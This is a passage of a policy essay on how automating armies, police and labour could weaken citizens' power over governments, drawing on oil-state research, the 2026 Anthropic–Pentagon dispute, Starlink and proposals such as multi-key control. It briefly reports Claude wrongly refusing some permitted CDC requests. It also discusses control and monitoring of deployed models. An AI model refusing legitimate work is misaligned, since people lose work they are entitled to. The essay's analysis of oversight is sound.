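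Full replacement would end people's power to check a government by refusing to carry out its orders, and even partial replacement would weaken it. Drutman and Mounk expect elites to still need a few people, if only to watch the monitors, but think elites could pay them so well that they would be unlikely to defect. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, points out that autonomous forces would still need supplies, maintenance and organization. Until machines replaced them too, the people who provided these could refuse to cooperate.

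Human forces can restrain a government even when nobody disobeys an order. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government cannot do too much harm to the people its soldiers and police come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. A government with automated forces would have no soldiers whose families' living conditions it had to consider.

### What else citizens could withhold

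Workers can strike even if nobody needs them as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. As a very rough guide, if workers account for 60 percent of output, a strike by half of them cuts output by 30 percent. If machines reduce the workers' share to 5 percent, the same strike cuts output by 2.5 percent.

This arithmetic understates what a few workers in critical jobs could do. Several thousand people who kept the power grid running could stop much more than their share of the economy by striking. But a government could afford to pay such a small group very well, and the group would have no particular reason to strike for anyone else's rights. Gartzke thinks knowledge workers are harder to exploit because a government can't force people to have good ideas and must reward them instead, but that protects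 them only while their ideas are better than a machine's.

Taxes give people leverage for a similar reason. A government funded by taxes on millions of wage earners has to keep most of them willing to pay. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would focus more on those companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a state funded by oil. In some ways the arrangement would be closer to the old parliaments of landowners, where rulers had to bargain with taxpayers, but only a small part of the population paid enough tax to matter.

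A pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's, so voting power does not depend on being useful in this way. But it does depend on candidates needing votes more than money. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of US households gave 10 to 15 percent of all campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. If AI concentrates wealth further, the owners could spend more on elections and lobbying, and use their influence to block taxes that would limit their wealth.

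Courts would be weaker than voters because they depend on other people to carry out their rulings. A ruling against a president has no effect unless officials and police treat it as binding. An automated force would do so only if somebody had designed it to, and the president might have influenced the design. Forethought describes a scenario in which military robots follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has clearly specified which comes first when they conflict.

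Divisions among the powerful have often helped ordinary people, as when Bismarck used universal male suffrage against his liberal opponents. But such divisions help only if the rivals need public support to win, as politicians do in an election. Two factions that each controlled an automated army might not need it.

Foreign rivals used to have a similar effect by forcing rulers to raise large armies. If machines decided wars, pressure from rivals would push governments to automate faster. Democracies might still have an advantage if their political freedom made them richer. Von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming democratic raises income per person by about 20 percent, but he sees no obvious reason why democracies would stay ahead once AI did most of the innovating. He also thinks AI could help autocrats process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

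### What oil-rich states suggest

Some governments already need relatively little from their citizens. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea of the "rentier state" to a 1970 essay by Hossein Mahdavy, who used it for states that receive large payments directly from abroad, especially for oil. A government with this income can tax people lightly, spend generously and pay its armed forces well. Citizens then have less reason to demand a say in government, and the government can more easily refuse. If political rights depend on a state's need for its people, oil should help dictatorships last.

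Researchers disagree about whether resource wealth prevents democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over two centuries and found no general tendency for it to do so. It criticized earlier studies for using short periods and not accounting for lasting differences between countries. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil-producing dictatorships became democracies at almost the same rate as others. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. For countries with at least $500 of oil income per person a year, the gap was fivefold.

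Andersen and Ross attribute the change to ownership. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the oil profits in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts and began to receive the money themselves. With AI, a government that owned the machines, or could take most of their profits, would resemble an oil state after 1980. If private companies kept the profits, the government would still need revenue from somewhere else, but the companies might become powerful enough to limit what it could do.

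A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many other countries also became more democratic over the same decades, so the study compared each country with the general trend among oil producers. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher than that trend would predict, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980.

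Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. One would expect this if governments began to need their citizens again. An unrelated event around the time of each peak could also explain the changes, though Andersen and colleagues think this unlikely. Even after their peaks, the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

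Smith and Waldner argue that the political resource curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears once they correct for the bias of studying only small states that survived. Many Latin American oil producers have become democratic, and Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may even have helped some new democracies last. But Ross (2015) reviewed the research and concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes dictatorships more durable. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say researchers have yet to reach a consensus, but find substantial evidence for the same claim.

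Most of this evidence is about dictatorships, but the worry about automation is mainly about existing democracies. Wiens, Poast and Clark studied the two separately in *The Political Resource Curse*, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. A dictatorship was less likely to become a democracy when it depended more on oil and other resources, but a democracy's chance of survival did not change appreciably with such dependence. Wiens and colleagues give Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States as examples of countries whose citizens could already hold governments to account before the large oil discoveries. But their data contain only 72 changes from democracy to dictatorship, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

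Windfall income can weaken elections without ending them. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) examines roughly 950 Brazilian municipalities, some of which receive offshore oil money under a formula based on geography, population and oil prices. Local politicians can't influence the formula, so the payments resemble a random experiment. Where local institutions were weak, the money made mayors more likely to win re-election. These mayors hired more public employees, spent more on administration and campaigns, and got more people to vote. Bhavnani and colleagues expected no such advantage where institutions were strong. Brazilian mayors can't abolish elections, so the study shows how politicians might use income from machines to stay in office while people continue to vote.

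The Gulf monarchies also show that the people an economy needs most are not always the best treated. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about a tenth of residents are citizens, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens can't vote their rulers out, but they receive generous benefits. The economy depends far more on foreign workers, yet they have fewer rights because the government can deport and replace them. Von Knebel suggests that elites in an automated economy might also look after their citizens to keep them content, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all.

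### Would existing rights survive?

The strongest objection to the pessimists is that rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. The experience of democracies with oil supports this, as does the fact that people kept the vote after the draft ended.

However, Norway's government still needs its people to work, pay taxes and staff the police. Countries that ended conscription still needed their people for these things too, and many of their soldiers and police would probably have refused to help abolish elections. No democracy has ever stopped needing its people as workers, taxpayers, police and soldiers all at once. The evidence is therefore reassuring about losing one kind of leverage, but it is much weaker evidence about losing all of them. Timing also seems to matter, since oil seems to do most harm where people had no hold on the government when the money arrived. People in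 today's dictatorships would probably have more to fear from automated force than people in established democracies.

Boix is fairly optimistic about rich democracies. He counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none in a country with income per person above $10,000 (in 1996 dollars). He also thinks elections correct problems before they become dangerous. If automation makes many voters poorer, politicians who want their votes have a reason to offer retraining, welfare or limits on the technology, whereas dictators don't face that pressure.

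The income figure may be a poor guide to a fully automated economy. Most rich democracies grew rich as their workers became more productive, so the figure cannot show whether democracy would be as safe if machines produced the wealth. The count also leaves out gradual damage, as in Hungary, which was well above Boix's threshold when its governing party began to weaken electoral competition after 2010.

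Boix says that elections can correct problems only if the shock is not too large or sudden and wealthy interests have not gained control of politicians. If machines took over most work within ten years, a country with elections every four years would have two or three chances to respond. That might be enough, since voters have sometimes changed policy greatly in one election. But they would need to act while their work and cooperation still mattered, when many of them might still have jobs.

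### Cheap drones in citizens' hands

Automation could also arm the public. Von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within about two decades. Orwell's argument about cheap and simple weapons extends to robots. If ordinary people could threaten a government with cheap drones, it might have to keep making concessions even if its army were automated.

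Von Knebel finds little connection between how many guns a country's citizens own and whether it is democratic. Libya had about 15 privately owned guns for every 100 people in 2007, but rebels still needed help from NATO aircraft to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Some scholars reply that citizens don't have to be able to win, because a government may give way if crushing them would take too many resources. Automation could also reduce the resources needed.

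Drones might also change which citizens have power. A peaceful movement succeeds partly by persuading many people to take part and some of the security forces to stand aside. A few people with armed drones can kill officials without persuading anyone, and a frightened public might then support harsher surveillance. Violent campaigns have succeeded less often than nonviolent ones. If automated police made peaceful protest useless, desperate people might turn to violence, but they wouldn't necessarily win democratic rights that way.

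### Machines that follow the law

Machines may not obey whoever runs the government. Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical rules, particularly in armies and governments, where many people will be watching. A force that reliably refused illegal orders could protect citizens better than human soldiers have, since soldiers have often repressed mass protests when a dictator needed them to. Machines would not fire out of panic or hatred, and a ruler could not win them over with higher pay.

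Whether this protection lasted would depend on who could change the machines' instructions. A president who wanted a human army to break the law would have to persuade thousands of people, some of whom might warn the public. With machines, the president might only need to change one set of instructions. Forethought also worries that leaders will demand more obedient systems during a crisis, when officials are in a hurry and an enemy may be ahead. Citizens would need safeguards that a leader could not remove alone.

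Even machines that always followed the law would enforce bad laws. France in 1850 and Louisiana in 1898 took the vote away by legal means, and a system that followed only the written law would have carried out both measures. Hungary's police could legally fine people who joined the 2025 Pride march in Budapest, but decided not to. An automated system enforcing the same law with enough cameras could have issued the fines that evening.

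## What citizens could still demand of the companies that own the AI

If machines replace soldiers and police, the leverage those people held passes to whoever can switch the machines off, change their instructions or refuse to supply more. That might be the government, the AI owners or both. What ordinary people could still demand depends on what those in control need from them.

| Who controls the force | What they need from the public | What the public could withhold |
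|---|---|---|
| The state, using machines it owns | Tax revenue, sites, electricity, some engineers | Votes, budgets, skilled work |
| The state, using machines or AI it rents from firms | The same, while the firms also need customers, staff, building permits and legal protection | The same, plus custom and permits |
| Firms with force of their own | Customers, staff, sites, electricity, and a state that tolerates them | Legal recognition, public contracts, skilled work |

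State ownership leaves citizens relying mostly on elections and the legislature. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so Congress could in principle stop paying for a robot army. But while unpaid soldiers would eventually go home, robots already built would need only electricity and repairs. The need for repairs might give leverage to the companies that do them. The United States owns its F-35 fighters, for example, but depends on Lockheed Martin for much of their maintenance, partly because it never bought all the technical data.

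The British East India Company, the best-known example of a firm with its own army, had more than 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century. It still depended on Parliament for its charter and, after a financial crisis in 1772, for a rescue loan. Parliament used that dependence to impose supervision, end the company's trading monopolies and, in 1858, take over its territories. The people the company ruled in India could not vote for Parliament. Their strongest leverage was that most of the company's soldiers were Indian. A mutiny by those soldiers in 1857 began the rebellion that ended the company's rule, a danger that a company with an automated army would not face.

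### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best recent evidence concerns arrangements in which the government rents AI from a company. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) use its model Claude without limits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

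American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, including permission for offensive cyber operations. But its terms for the Defense Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department still awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

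The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, WFMD reports. The dispute was largely about who would set the limits. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

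Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat, emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

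Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two procurement laws. Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, though the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. It found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same court had called Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses the "impetus" for the designation in an April order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

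On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Seventeen former officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let governments punish any company that fell out of favour (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

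Meanwhile the department found other suppliers. In early March it had given its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, said that the change was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men have reasons to play down any disruption, but even if the change was harder than they say, the refusal delayed the department only by months.

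The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models, which a user can run without the developer's continued help. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. His solution resembles that of rulers who build up rival units in case the army disobeys.

Anthropic kept some leverage because its new model, Mythos, was useful. In April, while the ban was in force, the company discussed working together on Mythos with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A firm with a clear technical lead can evidently refuse one part of the government and remain valuable to another, but that leverage lasts only until a competitor catches up.

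### What a supplier can switch off

Anthropic's two limits existed only in a contract, and it could not enforce them after delivering the model. Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter the deployed model or shut it down. The company could withhold only its future models and its agreement to new terms.

Ukraine's experience with Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows how much more power a firm has when it supplies a live service. Ukrainian troops use Starlink to communicate and to control some drones. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that its sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused because he did not want SpaceX to take part in what he considered a major escalation. The attack failed. Reuters later reported that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage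 during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that autumn, which SpaceX disputed.

Ukraine could not replace Starlink the way the Pentagon replaced Claude. In spring 2025 it had roughly 50,000 Starlink terminals, while the European operator Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand there. Ukrainian voters had almost no leverage over Musk. Governments with money had more, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for some of Ukraine's service. SpaceX's control over access has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 the company worked with the Ukrainian government to block unregistered terminals, which cut off many Russian units that had been using smuggled ones.

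Starlink is one of the clearest cases of military leverage passing to an AI owner, since Musk also controls xAI. It is hard to see this as a gain for ordinary people. Ukrainian voters could not hold Musk accountable when he refused to extend coverage for their elected government, which was defending its own territory.

### Staff, customers and neighbours

Employees of AI firms have sometimes stopped a military contract, but rarely the work itself. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google promised not to build AI for weapons and let the contract lapse the following year. The Pentagon continued Maven with other firms, including Palantir. Google dropped the promise in February 2025 and is now one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

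Other protests achieved less. In 2019, Microsoft kept a $480 million contract to supply headsets to the US Army despite a petition from its workers. Google fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. But in September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Employees had protested for months, and Microsoft had fired several of them. The press investigation seems to have been decisive, but the protests had made its findings harder for the company to ignore.

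Staff can have a lot of power when most of them act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. The employees had a job offer waiting and shares whose value depended on the company, so threatening to leave was far easier than giving up a career over a military contract. Their power also came from being hard to replace, so a walkout by researchers will matter less if AI does more of the research.

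Employees can also support a rival company's refusal. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief backing Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to Clearinghouse. They acted in a personal capacity, while their employers were replacing Anthropic.

Customers had a quicker effect that month. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Some people cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions, and Claude topped Apple's American download chart. Within days OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Staff had also complained, so customers were not the only source of pressure. A boycott works only against a firm that sells to the public, and only if the public learns what the firm has agreed to. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,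 Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

People who live near data centres can withhold land, water and electricity. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre project into the city. The developer went ahead outside the city limits with a design that used less water. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis the next month when it was about to lose a council vote. Such refusals can win better terms or move a project, but a firm can usually choose another town. It can also try to do without public utilities, as xAI did when it ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre before it had a permit.

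A coordinated national limit on new data centres would be much harder to escape. It would be most useful early, since a completed data centre no longer needs planning permission. But neighbours usually worry about bills, noise and water, and there is no sign yet that many would delay a data centre over how an army used it.

### A firm's refusal and a soldier's

A government that wants to crush a mass protest needs thousands of soldiers or police to obey, while a government renting AI needs only one adequate supplier to agree. Suppose four firms could supply a system for mass surveillance, and each has an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 1 in 16. If a good enough open-weight model is available, the government may not need any of them.

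Soldiers also refuse at a different moment, when they know their orders and may be facing the crowd. Anthropic had to decide in advance, in a contract, about uses it would never see, so its decision could not depend on whether a particular order was justified. But it refused before anyone had come to harm, whereas the generals in Bangladesh refused after weeks of killing.

Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives has some merit. Soldiers come from many families and regions, so a widespread refusal among them is some evidence of public feeling. At an AI firm, a handful of people decide whether to refuse, and they may be protecting the firm's reputation, its investors or their own politics. A citizen who welcomed Anthropic's refusal could easily disagree with a later one.

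However, soldiers who refuse orders are also unelected, and Anthropic did not prevent the department from buying elsewhere. Amodei offered to help it change suppliers. The case for allowing such refusals is that a government should have to persuade many independent people and organizations before it uses force on a large scale. One firm adds a little to that requirement, but it cannot replace the thousands of people whom a government used to need.

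### Human authorization for force

Requiring a person to authorize every use of force would preserve people's ability to refuse, but the number of people matters. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That gives the planner about 14 seconds for each strike. If the original 50 worked 80 hours each, they spent four person-hours on each strike. A law that required only human approval would allow planning by either one person or 50.

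Suppose each officer has a 10 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order, any one refusal stops it, and the officers decide independently. With 20 officers, the chance that somebody stops the order is 88 percent. With one officer, it is 10 percent, and probably lower in practice because a ruler can choose that officer for loyalty. A useful rule would therefore set a minimum number of people who are able to refuse, give them enough time and information, and protect those who do refuse.

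American policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the defence department wrote that policy and can rewrite it. A statute requiring human judgment, enforced by inspectors and courts, would be stronger. The European Union's AI Act excludes defence (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), so national parliaments would have to pass such a law. They would need to do so while the police and army still employ many people, because a ruler with an obedient automated force would have little reason to accept the law and nobody to make him follow it.

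### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Machines that refused unlawful orders would build restraint into the armed force itself. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" is compatible with this, since it does not cover unlawful ones. But it is hard to decide who should interpret the law and who should check the machines. The version of Claude that the Pentagon used had a monitoring system that scored requests for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

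The department also tests each model before using it. Those tests could confirm that a model refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, but they could also help officials find and reject such a model. The testers would therefore have to be independent of the head of government, and someone would have to verify that the machines in service were running the models that had passed.

Refusals can also be mistaken. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar mistake during an attack could kill soldiers or civilians. A developer that trained a whole army's refusals would also have great power over that army. Michael claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Lin found no evidence that it could, but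 a government would be right to worry about a supplier that could. Legislatures should therefore write the standard for refusals publicly, instead of leaving it to a firm's training staff. This safeguard has to be in place before deployment, because whoever controls a force that obeys every order can decline to add it later.

### Splitting control among several bodies

Control over automated force could require agreement from several institutions. For example, armed robots might operate inside the country only with digital keys from the executive, a court and the regional government. This would give a few institutions some of the power to refuse that many soldiers once had. The key holders would enforce the requirement by withholding their keys, provided that nobody could bypass them.

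America's National Guard shows how divided control can go wrong. State governors normally command it, but the president can take control in some circumstances. In June 2025 Trump took over about 4,000 California Guard troops despite the governor's objections and sent them to Los Angeles, where they stayed while the courts considered the case. In December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois while that case continued. Divided control restrained the president, but slowly, and it relied on human officers to obey the courts. With digital keys, the machines would not move until the other institutions had agreed.

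Requiring several keys could be dangerous in a war, when a missile may arrive within minutes. The rule could apply only to force used at home, although a government might then call its opponents foreign agents to get around it. Independent engineers would also have to check the locks. The locks and the checks should be part of the original design, because adding a lock later requires the cooperation of the person it would restrain.

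### Taxes and public ownership

A tax on AI use would serve the fair-burden argument more than the refusal channel, because it would make citizens better off without giving them anything new to withhold. In 2025 Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue a company earns from its model. On sales of $100 billion, that would raise $3 billion, or about $9 for each American. A much higher rate could pay for generous benefits, but it would make the government dependent on a few large firms for its income.

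Paying the money directly to citizens would not fully solve this. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to about $1,000, and the state's highest court later upheld his decision. Alaskans could still vote him out, and he did not win a second term. Their leverage came from being able to vote, though the dividend gave them a strong reason to do so.

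Tax authorities could enforce an AI tax most easily on data centres, which are hard to hide or move. Governments could introduce the tax after limits on automated force, so long as elections still decide who governs. Waiting is risky, though, because AI owners may soon be rich enough to block the tax.

Public ownership of AI companies would give citizens a share of the profits and possibly some control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on its board. A larger stake in an AI company, with voting rights, could let the public block a military contract. But if the president controlled those votes, citizens would lose one of the few organizations able to refuse him, and a government with a robot army would be stronger than if it had to rent the AI from a private company.

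An independent fund would be safer, with trustees whom the executive could not dismiss and shares that citizens could not sell. Courts and the legislature would have to stop the government from taking the fund's assets. Buying the shares early would cost less if AI firms keep growing. Citizens can also insist on a say in how the trustees vote while governments still need voters and workers.
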